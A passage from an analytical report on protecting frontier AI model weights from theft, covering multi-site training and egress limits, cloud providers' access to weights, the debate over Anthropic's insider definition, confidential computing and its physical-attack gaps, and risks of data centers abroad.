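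This concentration weakens step 1. At the end of 2025, New Carlisle and the Mississippi campus probably held more than half of Anthropic's compute, and the two Colossus sites held almost 90 percent of SpaceXAI's. Both companies had added a great deal of computing power while depending on a few sites.

Operators have multiplied more slowly at most developers. OpenAI's cloud provider in 2023 was Microsoft, and three years later it has three principal providers, plus landlords for future campuses. SpaceXAI still relies mainly on its own sites. Anthropic, the exception, went from two main operators to at least six in about a year, or nine counting signed contracts, while its largest site grew by about 70 percent. Power per site has grown fastest for the group as a whole, but for Anthropic the number of operators has grown fastest over the past year. Each new operator brings at least one site,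 so Anthropic's sites have multiplied too. Step 1 therefore holds more clearly for Anthropic than for the other four.

The pattern may be changing, because very large sites are running late. In November 2025 Epoch forecast that five sites would pass 1 GW of total power, including cooling, by July 2026. By late November 2026 Meta's Prometheus and Microsoft's site near Atlanta still appeared to be below 1 GW, judging by their IT power and Epoch's usual allowance for overhead. In September, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* that both developers were looking for 20 to 30 MW sites to meet demand in the meantime. A 25 MW site has room for about 12,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, and it takes 40 such sites to match 1 GW.

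Anthropic has contracted for about 15 GW, but Better Data Center Project could match only 5.9 to 9.6 GW of it to specific places. That leaves 5.4 to 9.1 GW without a known location. Five to nine campuses the size of New Carlisle today could supply all of this unlocated capacity. If a quarter of it went to 25 MW sites instead, that quarter alone would require 54 to 91 sites.

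## Training one model across several sites

Developers have added computing power mostly by enlarging their sites, which has limited the number of places that hold their best models. That could change if a training run needs more electricity than one campus can get, because the developer must then spread it over several. With the usual method, each campus holds a complete live copy of the newest model. The campuses must also repeatedly exchange data on the scale of the model for months. These transfers conflict directly with the egress limit, one of the strongest protections on RAND's lists.

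### Why a run might outgrow one campus

Electricity is the main constraint on the size of a single training site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* projected training clusters of 10 GW by the end of the decade, about eight times the power of today's largest site. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, said that some locations could readily supply 1 GW but that 5 GW would "take some work". Grid operators were taking over 55 months to process requests for 200 MW or more, and utilities worried that an AI company might go bankrupt after they built lines for it. A developer can avoid some of these problems by putting several smaller sites near power plants with spare capacity. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also predicted that power limits would push developers toward training across sites.

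Larger clusters also have more failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev et al., 2026) simulates a cluster of 1.2 million chips that each fail about once a year, so that some chip fails roughly every 26 seconds. A single synchronized run that could shrink after failures and grow back did useful work 58 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for eight loosely connected groups of chips. A developer might therefore divide a run for reliability alone, and loosely connected groups can be in different states.

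Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer one large campus when they can get one, because links between sites can fail and spreading out a run complicates the engineering and the permits. The 10 GW campus that OpenAI has leased from SB Energy would be big enough for the largest run Epoch AI considered, if SB Energy completes it. How often companies split training across sites depends partly on whether such campuses are finished on time.

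### How separate sites train one model

Most multi-site training uses data parallelism, in which every site holds an identical copy of the model. At each training step, the developer divides a large batch of data among the sites, and each site calculates how the weights should change to predict its share better. The sites exchange these proposed changes, called gradients, and apply their average to every copy, so the copies stay identical. A developer could instead give each site only some of the model's layers, so that no site had all the weights, but the sites would then have to exchange intermediate results within every step.

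Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby data center buildings, according to Epoch AI. In a 2025 test, Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Google has also placed one copy of a model in each "superpod", a large group of its chips, and connected superpods across data centers, according to notes titled *Multicluster training*.

Microsoft has gone furthest in public, with two sites it calls Fairwater, one in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and the other near Atlanta. They are roughly 700 miles apart, according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* In November 2025, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* announced a dedicated optical network to connect them. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* described a network of sites supporting a single training job and gave land and power as the reason for the distance. Mark Russinovich, the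 chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, said that training now takes "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that".

The hardware arrived later than the announcement implied. The first Wisconsin building began operating in April 2026, five months after the announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. WisBusiness' *Microsoft brings online ‘world’s most powerful supercomputer’ in Mount Pleasant* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had finished it. By July the Wisconsin site had 369 MW of IT power. The Atlanta site had 636 MW in four buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*. Together they have about 1 GW, less than Colossus 2 alone. No one has therefore yet had to train across these two sites to get enough power, although Epoch AI projects 2.3 GW in Wisconsin alone by mid-2028.

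Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Microsoft probably use both the Atlanta and Wisconsin sites. Microsoft did not name any model trained across both in its two announcements, so outsiders cannot tell how often the sites work together. A model trained across both is exposed to the weaknesses specific to each. QTS, a data center landlord, built the Atlanta site and leases it to Microsoft, and about 10,000 construction workers helped build the Wisconsin site.

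Smaller companies can now buy something similar. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a product that joins two QTS data centers 83 km apart into one cluster. It uses fiber from Zayo, networking from DriveNets and storage technology from WEKA, so a customer that trains a model there depends on five companies.

Bandwidth is not a major obstacle for a company willing to lay cable. Epoch AI estimated the cost of a 10 GW training run for a 72-trillion-parameter model, spread over 23 sites and 4,800 km of fiber. The sites would exchange gradients about every five seconds over links that carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the price of building the data centers. The security drawback could be larger. At the illustrative 1 percent risk per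 site used earlier, the chance of a theft through site-specific weaknesses would be 21 percent for 23 independent sites, compared with 1 percent for a single campus.

### Combining updates less often

Other methods need far less bandwidth. In DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication" training), each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for many steps without communicating. The sites then average the changes in their weights, use the average to update the shared starting weights, and repeat the process from the result. Each update also carries over part of earlier ones, a technique called momentum. In the DiLoCo experiments, this produced much better models than averaging the weights directly.

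Douillard and colleagues' newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, splits the weights into 24 fragments and sends one at each step, so the whole model crosses the link every 24 steps while the chips keep working. A coordinating program, the syncer, merges the fragments that have arrived without waiting for a site that has failed.

Douillard (2026) reported in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, a summary for Google DeepMind, that a simulated training run across eight data centers needed 0.84 gigabits per second of bandwidth, compared with 198 for conventional training. The team also trained a real 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. The full paper calls that speed comparison somewhat contrived, because the team had not reserved extra bandwidth as a company would for a large run. Models trained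 with the new method averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

These models are small. A model with 12 billion parameters is less than half a percent of the size of Kimi K3, and the largest in the quality comparisons had nine billion. But the method did better relative to conventional training as models grew, and Epoch AI judged low-bandwidth training technically feasible at frontier scale in *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?*

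Researchers are still trying to reduce the time that sites lose waiting for each other. Some earlier methods let sites keep computing during an exchange but then applied out-of-date corrections, which made training less effective. *LACCO* (Kopyshevskiy, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) keeps two versions of the weights and swaps them between computing and communicating, so that no site applies a correction left over from an earlier round. It beat the other methods tested that compute and communicate at the same time, on models of up to half a billion parameters and up to 16 groups of chips.

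The low-bandwidth designs also put weights in new places. In Google's version, each site copies the updated model into its host machines' ordinary memory after every step, and the syncer keeps a master copy on ordinary processors. Thiergart and colleagues' draft SL5 standard would allow weights to be decrypted only inside the AI chip, so Google's design would need changes to comply.

The number of live copies can also change during a run. A site that joins late receives the full weights and training state from another site. In one set of experiments, Douillard and colleagues began with four groups of chips and at times increased to as many as 16 to use otherwise idle capacity. Under RAND's SL3 list, several people approve each copy sent to a new data center, which would be hard to reconcile with adding sites whenever chips are free.

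### What crosses the boundary

Suppose two sites train a two-trillion-parameter model together for 100 days. Each training step takes 30 seconds, and each update uses one byte per parameter, or 2 terabytes. The table shows what each site has to send.

| Sites combine updates | Time between updates | Average rate | Data sent in 100 days, as a multiple of the model's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 30 seconds | 0.53 terabits per second | 288,000 |
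| Every 24 steps | 12 minutes | 22 gigabits per second | 12,000 |
| Every 1,000 steps | 8 hours 20 minutes | 0.53 gigabits per second | 288 |

Compression has a limited effect on the figures above. Douillard and colleagues found that cutting each number in an update to four bits, which would halve those figures, barely affected quality, but cutting it to two bits raised the model's error on held-out data by 32 percent.

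RAND's example limit of 5 percent a year would allow 100 gigabytes of this model to leave annually. A 100-day run that combines updates every 1,000 steps sends about 21,000 times as much data as the limit allows in that time. With four-bit updates, the limit would let the two sites combine their work once every ten years.

An update is about as large as the model, so loosening the limit enough to let updates through on a useful schedule would also let a stolen copy through. Monitoring traffic volume would not reliably reveal the theft, because one extra copy among 288 updates adds about a third of a percent to the total.

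Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their limit assumes the weights are much larger than anything that needs to leave. That assumption holds when a model sends out short text answers. Where it does not hold, as in training across sites, they say developers need other controls.

### What an interceptor would learn

The training method determines what someone tapping an unencrypted link would get. Decoupled DiLoCo sends fragments of the weights themselves, so in the example above an eavesdropper would have a complete copy after 24 steps, or 12 minutes. Of the seven methods that Kopyshevskiy and colleagues compared, including their own, two send weights and five send differences.

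Weight differences alone are less useful to a thief, who also needs the weights they apply to. But a thief who had stolen one earlier version of the model and knew the rule for applying updates could tap a link between sites and add each new difference to keep the stolen copy current.

With sound encryption, an eavesdropper sees only when data moves and how much. They can still estimate the number of parameters from the volume of each exchange and date the training run from the start and end of regular traffic. A sudden transfer of about three times the model's size may mean that a new site has joined, since a new site needs the training state as well as the weights. The developer can hide most of this by keeping the link full at all times. An eavesdropper can also record the encrypted traffic and hope to get the keys later, but the model will have lost value by then.

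An attacker would probably find it easier to target the ends of the link than the cable, because the machines that prepare and merge updates hold them unencrypted.

### The weight enclave rule

Thiergart and colleagues' draft deals with the problem by forbidding the connection. It describes an SL5 network that has no link to the internet but may span several sites and offices. Inside that network are weight enclaves, isolated networks for the systems that work directly with the weights, including those used for training. The draft sets three conditions:

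- Each enclave sits in a single physical facility.
- A developer may have enclaves at several facilities but may not connect them directly by network.
- Any transfer above an enclave's outbound limit travels on encrypted physical media, such as a drive that a courier carries.

The draft leaves open whether isolation should apply to a rack, a room or a building. The choice matters even within one campus, because Fairwater Atlanta's computing power is spread over four buildings.

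Thiergart and colleagues admit that training across distant sites may prove infeasible under the rule, or may require very different methods. For example, they speculate that sites could do reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, and exchange gradients once a day on physical media. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is producing the attempts, and Epoch AI notes that this is easier to spread across machines than the earlier stage of training on text.

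A courier could carry enough data, since one 2-terabyte drive a day is equivalent to a steady link of 0.19 gigabits per second, but the delay would be a problem. At 30 seconds per step, the sites would take 2,880 steps between exchanges, 120 times the interval that Douillard and colleagues used, and each correction would arrive hours late. LACCO's method of continuing to compute during an exchange might help, but Kopyshevskiy and colleagues tested it on models thousands of times smaller than this one.

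The draft permits encrypted links between sites for the rest of the SL5 network. It requires at least two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. Each must meet at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment. Devices certified as Type 1 by the National Security Agency meet a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even several such devices in series could secure a long-distance link between enclaves against a capable state, and they invite evidence that might change the rule.

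### Relaxing the rule or keeping it

The strongest reason to relax the rule is that a developer who followed it could train only on what one facility can hold, while a competitor that ignored it could combine several. If training runs do reach 10 GW, few developers would accept that disadvantage voluntarily, and the rule can't protect weights if nobody adopts it.

The draft also trusts encrypted links with other valuable secrets, such as research ideas, which can travel over the wider SL5 network. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights, that an algorithmic secret may be only a couple of lines of code. No egress limit can stop something so small. If two encryption devices are good enough for those secrets, it is fair to ask why they are not good enough for gradients. Couriers also have risks, because someone can bribe them or steal a drive, and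 every drive that enters an isolated network could introduce malicious code.

One way to relax the rule would be to treat two linked sites as a single enclave. The link between them would carry encrypted updates at full speed, and the egress limit would apply to everything leaving the pair. To get data out through the link, an attacker at either site would need to break the encryption or compromise the machines at each end.

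The argument for keeping the rule is that the limit is a hard cap, which Thiergart and colleagues intend to work even after other defenses have failed. The earlier illustration of a 1 percent risk per site assumed that an attacker who reached the last step had a 20 percent chance of getting the weights out. If a limit cuts that chance to 1 percent, the site's risk falls to 0.05 percent. Two sites with working limits then have a combined risk of 0.1 percent, compared with 2 percent for two sites without them. Encryption devices would make up some of that difference, but nobody has published good evidence of how much they would help against an OC5 attacker.

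States are also good at interception, and no developer can guard 700 miles of cable as closely as it guards a building. A link creates an opening for sabotage too, because an attacker who could alter updates at one site could damage the model at both. Thiergart argued in the talk that rivals' incentives for sabotage would rise steeply as AI begins to automate AI research.

For now, the case for keeping the rule is stronger, mainly because a developer with access to one of the largest sites still gives up little by training only there. The largest single site has more power than the two Fairwater sites combined. This case would weaken if training runs outgrew the largest campuses, or if a government tested the encryption devices against its own best attackers and vouched for them.

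Developers may have to choose before either happens. The task force's target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029. A company that has designed its training around linked sites by then would have to redesign it to comply with the current rule.

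## Weights on machines that cloud companies run

Splitting a training run across sites puts the weights in more buildings, but even a single rented building raises the question of what its operator could do with the live copies inside. In November 2025, that question led to a public dispute over whether Anthropic was keeping its security promises.

### Who controls a rented machine

Beneath the model's own software, a server runs layers of software that start the machine, divide it among customers and let administrators manage it remotely. On a rented machine, the provider usually controls some or all of these layers, and how much the developer controls depends on the kind of rental.

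| Arrangement | Who usually runs the software under the model | Who usually employs the people who can touch the machines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own campus | The developer | The developer and its contractors |
| Developer's machines in a landlord's building | The developer | The landlord, the developer and repair contractors |
| Whole rented servers, known as bare metal | The developer runs the operating system; the provider manages the hardware | The provider, its landlord and contractors |
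| Rented virtual machines | The provider runs the hypervisor; the developer runs the system inside it | The provider, its landlord and contractors |
| Provider sells access to the model through its own service | Mostly the provider | The provider, its landlord and contractors |

Whoever employs these people also decides how to vet them, but the draft SL5 standard would take much of that decision away. Thiergart and colleagues would allow only staff at the highest of five vetting levels to enter a protected area unescorted, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Everyone else, including equipment vendors, would need a constant escort. A developer could ask for these rules in a contract, but the provider would have to find and pay the people. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help.

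A cloud provider can agree by contract to vet its staff to a given standard, accept inspections, report break-ins and pay damages. Amazon also guarantees in its service terms that its operators have no access to customers' data on its Nitro System, the technology under its cloud servers. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, notes that such guarantees are difficult for outsiders to verify. The security firm NCC Group reviewed Amazon's design and reported in 2023 that it had found no gaps that would undermine the company's claims.

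However, a contract cannot undo the theft of model weights. Weights can be stolen through a provider that acts in good faith, because a technician who copies them for an intelligence service breaks the provider's rules as well as the developer's.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka leads Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that runs forums and events for people who work on AI safety. He compared Anthropic's use of cloud companies with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. At the time, the policy required some models to meet the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard, which was meant to resist attackers including criminal hackers, terrorist organizations and corporate espionage teams.

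Habryka started from the premise that a developer's weights are no more secure than the companies that host them. This applies RAND's point about the worst-protected usable copy to providers, and it is hard to dispute.

He then argued that ordinary cloud data centers held live copies of Claude, Anthropic's model. Customers could use Claude in many regions of Amazon's and Google's clouds, and Microsoft had just announced that it would offer Claude too. The number of sites is uncertain, because a provider can accept a request in one region and answer it from another, but his argument holds if even one ordinary data center had a copy.

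Habryka also claimed that if a senior executive at a provider ordered a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could tamper with the records that might expose it. He believed a competent team in that position could read the weights without much difficulty. He cited a paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular, on what a provider would need to do to protect weights from its own staff. He thought most of those measures were not yet standard in data centers.

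He concluded that Anthropic was probably violating its policy, because it had promised to protect the weights against corporate espionage teams, and such teams at its own cloud partners could probably take them. He did not think that hosting Claude with these companies was especially reckless.

Critics called the scenario far-fetched because such a theft would be a serious crime, and discovery would cost a company like Microsoft far more than a stolen model could earn. Habryka also thought it unlikely. He guessed there was a 50 percent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of the theft, and a 6 percent chance that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk within a year. He pointed to Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests for what he considered a smaller reward. But his conclusion depends little on the likelihood of an attempt, because the policy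 promised resistance to a class of attacker, however likely its members were to attack.

A more serious problem for Habryka's argument is an exemption in the same policy. Anthropic did not promise protection from about ten private groups with state-level resources and the ability to develop new kinds of attack. Habryka and several people he consulted thought this exemption did not apply to cloud providers, partly because a provider's team would not need a new kind of attack. But as written, the exemption depends on a group's capabilities, and Google and Microsoft are surely among the ten most capable private organizations in the world. On that reading, Anthropic never promised protection from them. The exemption would not cover the smaller companies that have since signed contracts to host Anthropic's models.

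### Who counts as an insider

Anthropic's staff did not rely on that exemption. Jason Clinton, its deputy chief information security officer, wrote that the company applied ASL-3 protections in cloud environments as it did everywhere else and had made no exceptions for its partners, though he said he could not discuss specific partnerships. He and his colleague Holden Karnofsky also pointed to a May 2025 revision that removed "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, the policy had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

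The policy defined a sophisticated insider as someone who had lasting access to "systems that process model weights", or who could request temporary access. It did not specify whether an insider had to work for Anthropic. Habryka had assumed that insiders did, and expected the exclusion to cover about 50 to 100 people. He estimated that the number would be 2,000 to 3,000 if it also covered everyone at the cloud companies who could get to the machines. The broader reading would exclude many of the people a thief would most want to recruit.

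Karnofsky thought the broader meaning of "insider" was natural and cited a US government definition. He doubted that thousands of people at the partner companies had authorized access to the weights, and he thought fewer outsiders than Anthropic staff met the definition. Habryka replied that the policy referred to access to the *systems*, and that a data center executive who could walk up to a server had that access without authorization to see the weights. Karnofsky then said he had been thinking of authorized access to the weights themselves and was not sure why the policy was worded that way.

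Both ways of defining "insider" were awkward for Anthropic. If the term includes everyone who can reach the machines, the policy doesn't promise protection against thousands of people whom most readers would expect it to cover. If it includes only people with authorized access to the weights, Anthropic has promised to resist attacks by a provider's technicians and managers. Karnofsky responded that people without authorized access would probably find it quite difficult to extract the weights, though he was not personally confident of this.

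Neither man conceded. Habryka thought there was about a 75 percent chance that a neutral judge would prefer his reading. Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording in the next version, and that the policy should focus on individual terrorists and small groups while models were at that level. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and has revised it three times since, most recently in May. It did not mention insiders or cloud partners in its public notes on those changes.

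For theft by a state, the definition makes little difference. The policy at the time excluded state programs that targeted Anthropic specifically and any insider a state had compromised. Anthropic was therefore not claiming SL4 or SL5 protection for these models under either reading, whether the compromised person worked for Anthropic or for Amazon. For security against states, the important question is a practical one: whether someone who can reach the machine can read the weights. Karnofsky could not settle it.

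### How confidential computing answers the question

One participant in the dispute said that he understood Claude's weights to run in a locked-down environment that received decryption keys only as needed. Anthropic has not said publicly which of its partners provide such an environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's paper does explain how one works. A typical version, with an AI chip that supports confidential computing, has five steps:

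1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor and AI chip, and vouches for the public key that goes with it.
2. The processor sets up a protected environment and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software never holds. It also calculates a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, for each program it loads.
3. The processor signs the fingerprints, and the AI chip signs a report on its own state. This proof of which software is running on which hardware is called attestation.
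4. The developer's key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If everything matches, it sends the key to the weights in a form that only the protected environment can open.
5. The environment decrypts the weights and passes them to the AI chip over an encrypted connection, with debugging features that could copy memory turned off.

Before step 4, a thief at the provider could steal only an encrypted file. Afterwards, the provider's administrators still control the rest of the machine, but they can't look inside the environment, and swapping in different software would change the fingerprints. NVIDIA has published a design that uses the same sequence to let developers run private models in customers' own data centers.

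How well the weights are protected depends heavily on who holds the keys. The cloud company's own key service is the most convenient option, but the company could then bypass the access rules and decrypt the weights. Anyone who took over the developer's administrator account could also decrypt them by editing the rules. A developer can instead run a key service on its own machines, but this is harder to build and has to communicate over an outside network. Another option is to generate the key inside the protected environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring the key to be generated there.

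The software inside the environment also has to be trustworthy, because it can read the weights. Both companies need to inspect its source code and check that the program they run was built from that code. An old version with a known flaw still produces a valid proof, so the developer has to take it off the approved list.

This protection now slows inference only slightly when it is configured well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, by a company that sells the technology, compared the same machine with the protections on and off. Well-configured inference lost about 1 to 3 percent of its speed, while poor configurations lost 30 to 40 percent. Training on eight chips lost 10 to 13 percent, because the chips encrypt everything they send one another. If that held across a 1 GW training campus, the developer would lose the work of 100 to 130 MW, equal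 to four or five of the 25 MW sites that developers have been looking for. Developers therefore have a much stronger reason to accept the slowdown for inference than for training.

There is also a commercial reason, because the same hardware keeps customers' questions private. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* gave a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch services of this kind by mid-2027. It argued that stealing the weights would then require breaking the protections that secure customers' questions.

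### Gaps in the protection

Commercial confidential computing is not designed to resist physical attacks. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of security technologies, says that manufacturers gave up this resistance in exchange for very low overhead. Customers must therefore still trust the cloud company to guard the hardware.

Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so a weakness in that processor weakens the AI chip too. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, avoids this by leaving the main processor out of the trusted part of the system. But chip features take years to develop, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers who want this protection must press manufacturers for it early.

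Outside experts also can't inspect much of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's technology, found that NVIDIA had published the source code for some components but kept most closed. The researchers had to reconstruct how the system worked before they could analyze it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic list physical protection among RAND's requirements for confidential computing at SL4 and SL5, along with keys that stay inside the environment and audited, signed code. A developer can arrange for the keys and the code but can't add physical protection to a commercial chip, so a rented machine has to rely on the locks, guards and vetting around it. This may be why *AI Security Priorities* ranks a tamper-proof hardware module for weights among its ten most important projects, separately from wider use of confidential computing, which it ranks fourth.

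### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three physical attacks on the protections in server processors. The last, TEE.fail, defeated the newest versions from Intel and AMD. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reported that the attack required physical access and control of the machine's operating system, but was cheap and simple. SecurityWeek quoted the researchers as saying that it also broke attestation for NVIDIA's AI chips, because those chips rely on the processors for attestation.

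The loss of attestation is especially serious because someone who can forge a proof might get a developer's key service to send the weights key to a machine with no protection, perhaps in another building. A physical break-in at one site could then expose weights that were never held there. A developer can reduce this danger by releasing keys only to listed machines at known locations.

The manufacturers replied that their products were not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel repeated an earlier statement to that effect in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix, and gave the same answer to a separate report in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD has made at least one exception. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, it announced fixes, as an extra layer of defense, for a flaw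 that also required physical access.

These replies are consistent with what the companies had promised. Since the manufacturers do not plan to fix this class of attack in the affected products, a developer that rents such machines must assume that a skilled person with time alone at the server can defeat the protection. Karnofsky's guess that unauthorized people would find the weights hard to extract may still be right for an administrator working remotely, but it is much less likely to be right for someone with physical access to the server.

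In 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, researchers found a way for a malicious cloud host to read protected memory on AMD processors and forge attestation reports using software alone. The finding affected a protection AMD had promised, because AMD had explicitly treated the host's startup software, which cloud companies control, as untrusted. All sites with the affected processors share this weakness until someone fixes it.

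Confidential computing still reduces risk, but how much depends on where the risk lies. In the earlier illustration, a provider had a 3 percent chance of theft through a company-wide weakness and a 1 percent chance through weaknesses at each campus. Suppose confidential computing cuts the company-wide risk to 1 percent but leaves the risk at each campus unchanged, because it does nothing about physical access. A provider with one campus then adds about 2 percent to the developer's risk instead of 4. A provider with ten campuses adds about 10 percent instead of 12, because most of its risk comes from the campuses.

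### What newer chips change

NVIDIA has extended its protections with each generation. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100, from the Hopper generation, encrypted traffic between the processor and the AI chip but left the chip's own memory and the direct links between chips unprotected. The paper says the next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both, but it relied on the product's description because no cloud company then offered confidential Blackwell chips for testing. Its account of the chip's memory conflicts with Jain and colleagues and with the draft SL5 standard, which describes data there as readable.

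The newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, protects a whole rack. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a single protected area that spans 72 AI chips, 36 processors and the connections among them. This suits frontier models, which often need many chips at once. VentureBeat presented the system as a way to verify a cloud provider's security cryptographically instead of relying on contracts.

That is true of the provider's software, but less true of its physical security. Encrypting every connection gives an intruder fewer places to read data. The racks also use NVIDIA's own processors, so the published attacks on Intel and AMD processors do not apply to them directly. But the chips still need unencrypted data to compute, and a signed proof of which software is running does not show who has physical access to the machine.

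NVIDIA's improvements also don't protect weights on other companies' chips. The protection of Anthropic's models on Trainium chips and TPUs depends on what Amazon and Google build. If an AI chip lacks its own confidential computing, a developer can attach it to a protected processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this approach is not completely secure.

### Large clouds and newer providers

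The large cloud companies have had longer to limit what their own administrators can do. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic named Amazon, Google and Microsoft as major providers with confidential computing products. *Confidential LLM Inference* found that only Microsoft and Google offered confidential H100s for production use in September 2025. Amazon had the Nitro guarantee and the outside review. The large clouds also store secret data for the US government, which suggests they know how to control insiders. Habryka objected that Claude runs in their ordinary data centers.

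A large cloud provider can still have weak security. In 2023, hackers obtained a key belonging to Microsoft, one of the largest providers, and used it to enter Outlook accounts. Habryka suspected, without much confidence, that Microsoft's data centers were less secure than Amazon's or Google's.

Specialist providers are now catching up by buying protection from NVIDIA. CoreWeave offered Vera Rubin racks by October 2026, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). Later that month, NVIDIA introduced Confidential Bare Metal, which lets frontier developers run protected models on dedicated servers at outside clouds, including newer ones (Sina, 2026, *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据*). A provider that could never have built something like Nitro can therefore offer hardware isolation soon after opening.

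Other tools are less mature. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a format from the security company OPAQUE that ties weights to machines the weights' owner has approved. A common format could help a developer apply the same rules at many providers, but OPAQUE's public demonstration used made-up evidence instead of proofs from real chips.

A cloud company that buys chips has to arrange guards, staff vetting and repair procedures separately. A specialist that rents space may depend on a landlord's staff as well as its own, and it has had less time to learn which of them to trust. But a provider that builds a campus for one developer can plan the site's security from the start. Fluidstack, whose head of security contributed to the draft SL5 standard, may be in that position with Anthropic.

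There seems to be no public comparison of how well large clouds and specialists keep intruders away from their machines. The available evidence suggests that the large clouds isolate software better and submit to more outside review, but it does not show which group guards its buildings better. A specialist that has installed NVIDIA's newest protections has probably closed much of the software gap, so its physical security is the most important thing for a developer to inspect before sending it a live copy of a model's weights.

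Some providers, including Google and SpaceX, also compete with the developers they host, which gives them a motive to steal the developers' weights. Confidential computing is most useful against such a rival, because it would have to send someone to tamper with the hardware instead of quietly copying the weights from an administrator's account.

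## Data centers in other countries

An outside operator brings its own staff, software and weaknesses. A site abroad is also subject to a foreign government, which has powers that no landlord or cloud company has. Brookings argued in August 2026 that American policy should specify which assets and workloads can go to which countries, and under what conditions. Its paper opened a nine-month project and does not yet answer those questions.

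### What the host government can do

A host country's laws may let officials compel a company to disclose data or change how it operates. Brookings notes that even close allies have legal and intelligence systems that do not always align with American interests. A data center in the United States is also subject to such orders, but only from the US government.

If a government orders a local operator to hand over model weights, what it gets depends on who holds the encryption keys. If the developer keeps them outside the country and the machines use confidential computing, the operator can hand over only encrypted files and access to the hardware. A developer that learns of the order can also withhold the keys and stop running the model there. The danger is greater if officials approach a local contractor who must keep the request secret, because the developer may not find out.

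Spying on a data center gives no warning. Any intelligence service has more legal cover and more access to communications networks at home than abroad. An operation that would be difficult for a foreign service to run in Texas may be routine in its own capital.

Building data centers abroad can also help other countries' spies. Shah and Feldman think equipment is much easier to tamper with outside the United States, where American regulators have less reach. They note that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are building across Southeast Asia while American firms look for space in the same markets. By their count, data centers that rent racks to several companies make up more than 90 percent of the world's public data centers and roughly a fifth of global computing capacity. Sharing a data center could give a company the opportunity to steal weights from a neighbor's rack, but they cite no case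 of this.

Vetting staff is harder abroad because the host government holds much of the useful information. A private company may need government help to vet its staff well, and the host government is best placed to give it, but the developer may be trying to keep that government's agents out. A developer could fly in its own staff, but guards, electricians and repair crews are usually hired locally.

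In a crisis, the host country can send soldiers, as Myanmar's military did in 2021. The developer's best defense is to cut off access to the decryption keys and erase the machines before the soldiers reach them, which it can do with a few minutes' notice and a working connection. This defense fails if the host seizes the building and the network at the same time and keeps the power on, because confidential computing was not designed to withstand a skilled attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

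Costly data centers also give the host country bargaining power. Brookings warns that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on sites abroad, host governments could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and moving out would be expensive. A developer with billions of dollars invested may accept local inspectors or staffing rules that it would otherwise refuse, which could put the weights at risk. But the United States has bargaining power too, because the host needs American chips, spare parts and software, and Washington can stop approving them.

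These powers cover every site in a country, so the earlier formula needs one more factor, (1 − *h*), for each foreign country, where *h* is the chance of a theft that the host state carries out or assists. Suppose, for illustration, that *h* is 2 percent and each campus has its own 1 percent risk. With a provider the developer already uses, one new campus adds a theft risk of about 3 percent abroad and 1 percent at home. Ten campuses in one foreign country add about 11 percent, compared with 10 percent for ten at home. Ten campuses in ten foreign countries add about 26 percent. The number of host governments can matter more than the number of campuses abroad, although *h* would be far lower for a close ally than for a state that badly wants its own frontier model.

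### The March 2026 strikes

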